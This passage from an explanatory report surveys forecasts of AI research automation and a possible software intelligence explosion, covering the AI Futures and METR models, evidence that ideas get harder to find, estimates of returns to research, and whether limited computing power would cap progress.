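In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it would follow in less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments, but he trusts the model less to predict takeoff than to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. He expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more in the near future than new evidence about the inputs.

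Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was mid-2032. About three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. One stated reason was a new version of METR's time horizon measurements. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

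A better method moved the model's date for automated coding about five years later. Then, within three months, new evidence and other changes moved the personal forecasts more than a year earlier. Revisions this large suggest that the individual dates deserve little confidence, though the forecasters have at least explained the changes.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR wondered how much of this complexity was necessary. He found that changing one parameter, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which he spent about 15 hours on. Its model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

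Kwa extends Jones's equation to partial automation. With A for the software level, as before, it becomes

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's 2023 model, people move to the remaining tasks, so automating 90% of the work gives each of those tasks ten times as much labour. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) measure how strongly research responds to labour and to computing power. Another equation links automation to effective compute, C · A:

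f / (1 − f) = (C · A / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises with further progress. Since f never quite reaches 100%, people always do some of the work.

Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. His median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, though the same note also gives mid-2032. Most of his simulations show between 300 and 3,000 times as much research by 2035.

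In the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Software currently improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, the increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full model gives a later date than this rough calculation, so AI's help with research doesn't make up for discoveries getting harder and computing power growing more slowly after 2029. That help is modest because, with the same mid-range values, 62 times as much labour makes research only 2.4 times as fast.

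In Kwa's simulations, software improves very fast but more slowly than exponentially. His model therefore supports the claim that AI may soon do nearly all AI research, but not the claim that software progress will then accelerate. The model can't settle whether it will, because he deliberately left out full automation and research taste. He also left out AI's effects on the wider economy. He notes that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

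Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. In his own model, 99% automation comes after 2036 only if automation responds slowly to better AI and new improvements also get much harder to find. That conclusion depends on his estimate of how much research AI could already do in January 2026, which he based on other forecasts and on asking around. People may not be good judges of this. The AI Futures Project points out that an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

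## The view that progress stays steady or slows

In Kwa's model, software improves more slowly than exponentially even though AI does nearly all AI research. Economists who study growth have an older reason to expect something similar. In most fields they have measured, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research. People who hold this view mostly accept that AI will do a growing share of the work, but they expect harder problems and the tasks AI can't do to offset much of the gain.

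### More researchers for the same growth

The main evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They define *research productivity* as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of people the money could hire.

In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Research productivity, the growth produced per unit of research effort, has therefore fallen 41-fold. It halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Other fields show similar declines.

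| Field | Period | Research productivity halves every | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 13 years | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 10 years | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, two estimates | 1969–2009 | 7 or 11 years | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 7 years | – |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 6 years | 1.1 |

The size of the decline depends on what counts as research. The 18-fold decline for chips becomes 8-fold under the narrowest count of all firms' spending and about 350-fold for Intel alone, but no version shows constant productivity. Research productivity did rise in a few other fields. One of two estimates for cotton shows an increase, and productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s before falling steeply. A young field can apparently have a period in which ideas get easier to find, and AI research might be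 in one.

Jones's equation shows how quickly progress would slow if research effort stopped growing. With a β of 3.4 and a starting rate of 1.5% a year, US productivity growth would halve after about 20 years. Growth in chip density, with a β of 0.2 and a starting rate of 35% a year, would halve after about 14 years. Chips would be 32 times as dense by the time their growth rate halved, while US productivity would have risen by only 23% when its growth rate halved.

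These figures are less discouraging for AI than they first appear. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips have by far the lowest β in the table. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips drew in researchers unusually fast, so they used up the easier ideas sooner. If λ is 1, the β of 0.2 for chips gives returns to research of 5, far above the threshold for acceleration, while the β of 3.4 for the whole economy gives about 0.3. The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong, but it doesn't show whether AI software is above or below the threshold.

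Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. Measured in transistors added, each researcher now achieves over a million times as much. The point about language is fair, but percentages are the right unit for a takeoff calculation, because doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, however many doublings came before.

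The historical record also comes from a time when researchers were human and their numbers grew slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. They estimate that after full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the AI workforce 100-fold in months or years.

### The tenth that AI can't speed up

That reply assumes AI can do all of the research. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth, but expects the acceleration to be slowed by *weak links*, tasks that hold back the whole when everything around them improves. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but somebody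 still has to decide which one.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on coding and analysis and 10 on deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding and analysis instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days, so research becomes at most ten times as fast. If a share s of the time stays unchanged, the maximum speedup is 1/s. The last column shows the speedup if AI makes its part only ten times as fast.

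| Share of time unchanged | Speed-up if the rest is instantaneous | Speed-up if the rest is 10× faster |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1.35× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.8× |
| 10% | 10× | 5.3× |
| 5% | 20× | 6.9× |
| 1% | 100× | 9.2× |

The top row corresponds to a recent figure from Anthropic, reported by Chan and colleagues. The company says that AI, with only high-level supervision by people, did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If these were shares of research time, the limit would have risen only from 1.01 to 1.35. Automation can therefore spread quickly for a while with little visible effect on the pace of progress.

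Most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated. In the working-paper version, Jones writes that faster economic growth "requires the vast majority of the weak links to be automated away". Progress could also accelerate under the same arithmetic. If the unchanged share halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the limit on research speed doubles every year. With λ and β both at 1, doubling research effort every year eventually makes software double every year as well, which is steady exponential growth. If the share instead falls by two percentage points a year, the limit rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and disappears in the fifth year. Research speed then grows without bound as the last tasks are automated, and at some point it outpaces any fixed β.

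So a weak link prevents acceleration only if it lasts. Davidson and colleagues rely on the same point in their study of innovation networks, which finds that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues accept this finding but admit that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

The 1/s limit also assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers can exceed the limit if they can run a hundred simulations instead of thinking carefully about one experiment. Under Davidson's range for automation, described earlier, automating 90% of tasks could multiply research by 10 to 1,000.

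Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure weak links from history. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people on individual tasks, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks to machines, which improve quickly. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute around half of past growth to automation. That growth stayed close to 2% a year, so they see a long period of automation as compatible with steady progress. They warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

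### Erdil's case for two more decades

Economists usually look at the whole economy, but Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, also makes a case about AI itself. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he expected full automation of remote work to take about 20 years, with about a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

Erdil based his estimate on revenue because no test measures how close AI is to automating all remote work. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from jobs they could do remotely, and asked when chip maker NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would take seven or eight years. But annualised revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil considered the slower projection too pessimistic and chose a path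 in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

Small slowdowns in growth greatly lengthen the timeline. If seven doublings remain and the first takes a year, steady exponential growth completes them in seven years, while Erdil's path takes 26. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, adjusted for inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

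So far, the slowdown hasn't come. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew 106% over the year to July 2026. Annualised revenue therefore rose by about $50 billion a quarter, which fits the seven-to-eight-year extrapolation better than the 20-year one. This evidence is imperfect because chip sales reflect what buyers expect AI to earn as well as what it earns now.

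Erdil's next argument is about the cost of running AI. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but in early 2025 AI agents were less than ten times faster at the kind of research they did. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains are good at. AI might then need as much computing power as all the brains it replaces. In late 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, roughly 1/2,000 of his estimate for all human brains together. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, their total computing power would overtake that of all human brains within 20 years.

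This calculation applies to replacing the world's workforce. Replacing a few thousand AI researchers would take far less, so Erdil also has to argue that AI companies won't automate their own research much earlier. He says that a researcher's job is messier than writing code and analysing results, and that software progress depends on experiments and data as well as thinking. He adds that many software improvements work only on very large models, so researchers might stop finding them if computing power stopped growing.

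Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work to be automated, because it is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. The rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic supports this view, although it is the company's own measurement and provides little evidence about the hardest tasks.

Erdil calls his arguments against a software explosion "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, software progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He also finds a wider economic acceleration quite plausible once AI has automated much of the economy and the supply of chips and data can grow with it. He therefore disagrees with Eth and Davidson mainly about what has to happen before progress can accelerate.

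### Slow progress or slow adoption

Some people usually counted as sceptics expect AI to improve quickly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones accepts that AI's capabilities have grown rapidly and will continue to do so, but expects the economic effect to be modest in the medium term.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged whole factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant.

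Slow adoption can also hold back capability. Makers of self-driving cars needed experience on real roads and could gather it only as fast as safety allowed. The argument is much weaker for AI research, where a company can use a new model the same day it builds it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals and factories while software progress inside AI companies accelerates. Risks can also grow quickly even if economic benefits arrive slowly. Jones notes that damaging one link can break a whole chain, so an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm by hacking the financial system.

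Economic forecasts vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's paper for output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, 4% is less than 0.3 percentage points a year. But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites the same paper's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double output in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Past automation is a poor guide to that timing if AI learns new tasks faster than earlier machines did.

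### What forecasters and researchers expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Someone who held both median expert views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050.

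The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could meet most definitions of AGI years before it meets this one. A late date also doesn't determine the shape of the curve, since progress could be slow until 2045 and explosive afterwards. The institute itself warns, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

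Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Eleven mentioned computing power as a constraint and five mentioned data.

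Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad, which would make judgement the 10% of the work that stays slow in a weak-link model.

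Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false, and sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. One academic said that raising the subject at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

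The sample can't show how common any of these opinions is, because Field and colleagues chose whom to invite and only 25 of those 182 people took part. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which each generation of AI builds the next "faster and better", "resulting in exponential growth". Someone who expects steady exponential growth could accept that outcome but reject the idea that each generation will build the next faster and better.

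## How strongly progress responds to more research

People who expect a software explosion often use the same equation as people who expect a slowdown, but with r, the returns to research effort, above 1 instead of below it. AI has not yet done all the research, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did the work and assume it will stay roughly the same.

### Growth rates reveal r but not λ and β

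The estimate needs historical data on software efficiency and research effort. Efficiency growth is usually measured by how much less computing power a program needs each year to do the same job equally well, and effort by a figure such as the number of people publishing in the field. In Jones's equation, if effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort eventually equals λ/β, or r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call estimating r from this ratio the naive method.

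Suppose a program's efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years. Efficiency grows twice as fast as the number of researchers, so r is 2. But many pairs of λ and β fit this history equally well.

| λ | β | Each year, more researchers multiply the pace by | Each year, harder problems divide it by | After full automation, each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
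| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 71% as long as the last |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 84% as long |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 93% as long |

The two effects cancel in every row, so efficiency keeps doubling once a year, and it would be impossible to tell the rows apart from such data alone. A sudden change in effort could reveal the difference, because if the number of researchers doubled overnight, progress would immediately become twice as fast in the first row, 41% faster in the second and 15% faster in the third.

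Real data rarely make it easy to separate λ from β. In the US economy from 1948 to 2014, research effort and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes the 67 years of data about as informative for separating λ from β as three years of uncorrelated data. They estimate the ratio at about 0.25, but only by assuming that research effort matters. Their statistical test couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. That is hard to believe, but Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy still depend partly on an assumption that their data don't confirm.

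### Estimates for five kinds of software

Computer chess has the best data. Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test proposed changes on a shared platform that records how many tests it completes each day. Erdil and colleagues used that count to measure effort. They measured efficiency by converting each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. Effort and efficiency didn't rise in step, so they could estimate both λ and β. They found a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83.

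The naive method divides the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in tests, which gives a much higher r of 2.4. On the fitted values, 23% growth in tests can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. The faster growth observed presumably includes easy early gains and a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and the number of authors publishing on the subject. They therefore started with a *prior*, a wide range of values they considered possible before looking at the data, and used the average rate of improvement to narrow it. The prior had a median of 1 for both λ and β.

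| Software | Efficiency doubles every | λ | β | r | 90% range for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 1.5 years | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | roughly 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.41 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.48 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 2.14 | 0.65 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

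Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, and here a system is more efficient if it needs less data. Logic solvers check whether conditions can all be true at once, while linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1.

Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because it has the best data. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, prefer the computer vision estimate because that field is closer to modern AI. Both reasons are sensible, but the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. One problem with the chess estimate is that it measures effort in tests rather than people. Another is that developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas, in which case progress would cause effort as well as result from it.

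### Three fields of AI research

Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured effort by the number of published papers, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. The central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the 90% intervals are 0.727–2.094, 0.380–2.708 and 1.069–3.212.

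Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so they are compatible with progress that slows after full automation. The third, for language models, lies wholly above 1. That is the most relevant field, and its central estimate is also the highest. But the three results support one another less than they seem to, because each comes from narrowing a wide prior with a single growth rate, and a flaw in that method would affect all of them. The intervals also depend on the equation being right and on papers being a good measure of effort.

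The average λ of 1.40 from these estimates is suspiciously high, because duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. λ might exceed 1 if researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. But Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates, by Sequeira and Neves (2020), that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort.

A more likely explanation is that the method can't measure λ. The prior used by Erdil and colleagues, whose approach Ho and Whitfill follow, gives λ an even chance of being above 1. If the growth rates suggest an r of about 1.4, λ has to be larger than β, but the data don't determine how large either is. The average β stayed at 1.01, almost exactly what such a prior would give, and the estimate of λ rose to fit the ratio. In the earlier estimate for computer vision, the 90% range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Ho and Whitfill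 consider a λ above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than the separate estimates of λ and β.

If they are right, the threshold calculation still holds, but the predicted acceleration may not. Chess is the only software in the table whose λ could be estimated with much precision. With chess's λ of 0.39 and an r of 1.39, β would be 0.28, and each doubling after full automation would take 93% as long as the one before, instead of 76%.

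### Computing power grew at the same time

A high λ might also mean that something other than extra researchers was speeding up progress. The obvious candidate is computing power, which researchers need for experiments and which grew enormously over the same years.

Ho and Whitfill's second estimate includes computing as well as staff. They use figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. To combine the two, they assume that each matters in proportion to its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, and after some adjustments they give computing a weight of two-thirds. Total research input then grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training language models grew slightly more slowly, about threefold a year, so r is about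 0.96. With staff as the only input, the same figures would give 1.3.

That 0.96 applies to a period when both labour and computing power were growing. If computing power stops growing, a larger AI workforce increases only the labour part of research input, which has a weight of one-third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. The highest central value, 1.9, becomes about 0.6. Even with a weight of 59% for computing, the lowest they consider plausible, it would be 0.8.

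This is the most serious objection to the estimates above 1, but the correction may be too large. Eth and Davidson point out that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. If that compute fell as fast as software improved, there would be no reason to divide by three. The correction is right only if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, or if needing less compute per experiment doesn't help for some other reason.

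### Algorithms that work better at large scale

Growing computing power can also make software appear to improve when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose a new algorithm's advantage over an old one doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. The computing power used for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. Efficiency relative to the old algorithm would then double every 20 months even if researchers discovered nothing more. An economist comparing efficiency with the number of papers would mistakenly attribute that growth to new research.

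*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that this has happened. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues replaced a small language model's modern components with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design used for comparison. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Even with other innovations from published studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

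They then trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM, which grew to 29-fold as they trained models to a higher standard. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. Later changes to the Transformer's components helped about equally at every size they tested.

Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the effect of a 2022 correction to how developers divide computing power between larger models and more training text. This correction, too, matters more at large scale. Together with the switch to Transformers, it accounts for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could explain up to 2023. That figure relies on a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

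The effect on r is smaller than the gap between 100 and 22,000 suggests, because a growth rate depends on the logarithm of the total gain. A 100-fold gain over those 11 years implies a bit less than half the growth rate of a 22,000-fold gain. If the small-scale figure were right for language models, the central r of 1.9 would drop to about 0.9. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill has argued separately that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high. That would lower r by only 23%.

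The small-scale figure may also be too pessimistic, because AI companies already have a great deal of computing power. A researcher who discovered the Transformer today could use its full large-scale advantage without waiting for more chips. But if the stock of chips stayed fixed, existing algorithms would lose the extra advantage they gain each time computers grow. Eth and Davidson add that each new scale may have brought its own supply of easy discoveries. If so, finding new ideas would get harder more quickly on a fixed stock of chips than it has so far.

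### What to count as research and as progress

Counts of papers and authors measure research effort only roughly. A paper might take a weekend or a year, and companies don't publish all their work. Ideas also cross between fields. The Transformer uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind it. Counting OpenAI's staff similarly misses the academic research that OpenAI draws on.

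Leaving some researchers out of the count doesn't affect r if their number grows at the same rate as the number counted. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Including universities would lower the growth of research input and raise r. The table starts from their OpenAI figures and changes one assumption at a time to show how much such choices matter.

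| Assumption | r |
|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's figures | 0.96 |
| Only staff count as research input | 1.3 |
| Including universities lowers input growth to 2.2-fold a year | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency doubles every 14 months | 0.5 |
| Training efficiency doubles every 5 months | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months | 1.6 |

The 2.2-fold figure is only an illustration. The 5 to 14 months is Epoch AI's 95% interval for language models from 2012 to 2023, and it allows values of r from well below 1 to well above 1. The 4.5 months is a more recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use for the first doubling in their calculation. If progress is that fast, the older values of r may be too low, because they assume slower progress. But r also depends on research input, which may have grown faster in recent years too.

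These all measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run is limited by *runtime efficiency*. In image recognition, the two improved at almost the same rate. OpenAI found that runtime efficiency doubled every 15 months from 2012 to 2017 and training efficiency every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. For language models, runtime efficiency may be improving faster. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. That drop reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as better software, but if even half of the improvement came from software, runtime efficiency would be improving about as fast as training efficiency.

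The estimates also leave out the progress developers make after a model's main training by fine-tuning it on particular tasks, giving it tools or finding better ways to prompt it. Eth and Davidson report that a single such innovation often improves performance in a particular area as much as training with five times the computing power would, and occasionally as much as 100 times would. They think that gains which multiply those from better training might as much as double r, and that new abilities might plausibly double it again.

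This correction is convincing in direction but less so in size. A single fivefold gain spread over five years adds only about 30% to the growth rate of software that otherwise doubles every eight months. To double r, later improvements would have to add as much growth every year as better training does. They would also have to come from researchers already counted, because adding people raises the growth of research effort too.

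Together, these corrections don't settle whether r is above 1. The largest one supported by spending data is the correction for computing power, and it lowers r. So r is somewhat more likely to be below 1 than the published central estimates suggest, at least if computing power stays fixed and experiments don't come to need much less of it.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical work on the same historical data would add little, and they propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Random assignment can separate the effect of computing power from that of growing staff or better ideas, which past data can't do. Randomly varying the number of researchers, or of AI agents doing research, would measure λ in the same way.

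Another experiment would vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much of what people call software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, though AI might learn to produce better data itself. They also want to know whether algorithms that work in small models still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make discoveries with little compute, and a fixed stock of chips limits progress less.

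Gundlach and colleagues addressed the last question in experiments published the same month as this proposal. They found that small experiments would have given fairly accurate estimates of how much most changes since 2017 helped, but large underestimates for the Transformer. Testing this at the scale of today's leading models would take as much computing power as training one, so only a few companies could do it.

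Those companies could also supply better data without running any experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how they split research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. Ho and Whitfill had to guess at such a split from one company's budget for one year, and their most important correction depends on that guess.

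## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power

Researchers can judge few ideas for improving AI by thought alone. To find out whether a new training method helps, they usually have to train one model with it and one without it, and both runs need computing power. Skilled researchers need less of it because they try the most promising idea first, test it on a smaller model, find bugs before the run starts and stop failing runs early. If a company fully automated its AI research without adding chips, it could have millions of AI researchers but no more computing power for experiments than before. Whether progress then accelerated would depend on how much more they could learn from the same chips by thinking better.

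### The substitution formula

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a production function that has a *constant elasticity of substitution*, or CES:

E = (a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- E is effective research effort. It replaces L in Jones's equation, so the pace of progress is proportional to E^λ.
- K is the computing power available for experiments.
- L is research labour, human or AI.
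- a is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) determines how easily labour and computing power replace each other.

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1.

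Suppose K and L both start at 1, so E is also 1, and L then grows while K stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and E approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ). With equal weights, which the table uses, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^a · L^(1−a) and E has no ceiling. E also has no ceiling if ρ is positive.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10× labour | With 1,000× | With 1,000,000× | With unlimited labour |
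|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | no limit |

The weights matter too. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 drops from 5.7 to 2.8.

A company that has reached the ceiling on research effort doesn't sustain its faster progress, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If effort can rise at most M-fold, progress is back to its old pace by the time software has improved M^r-fold, where r is the returns to research effort. If M is 5.7, that improvement is 5.7-fold when r is 1 and 11-fold when r is 1.4. If M is 32, it is 32-fold and 128-fold for the same values of r.

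Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what the formula does to the threshold for explosive growth when computing power is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the threshold is the familiar one, r above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight of labour has to be above 1. This is why Ho and Whitfill, who gave labour a weight of one-third, divided their estimates by three.
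- If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. So if σ is below 1, the estimates of r above 1 give little reason to expect an explosion, at least when better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need.

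### Evidence from other industries

Epoch AI used this kind of formula to argue that limited computing power would end a software explosion before software had become even ten times as efficient. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy, where labour and capital are commonly complements. Its example was a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put σ at 0.7 for US manufacturing, corresponding to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson quotes and answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

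Davidson wasn't sure where the tenfold figure came from, but the calculation above gives a similar result, with progress returning to its old pace after a 6- to 11-fold improvement. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap research speed at between 2 and 100 times today's.

Epoch AI had earlier noted that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, software progress could slow once hardware stops improving.

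One of Davidson's objections to the manufacturing estimates is that Epoch AI has to extrapolate them far beyond the data. Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while full automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the exact ceiling it gives, though the true ceiling could be higher or lower.

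Davidson has other reasons to think ρ is higher. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. Jones has suggested that this is because firms can't use a sudden abundance of labour well at first, but in time they invent production methods that suit it. A factory might take decades to adapt, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. In the extreme case, they could replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He admits that this isn't feasible, and the AIs would also need chips to do that arithmetic.

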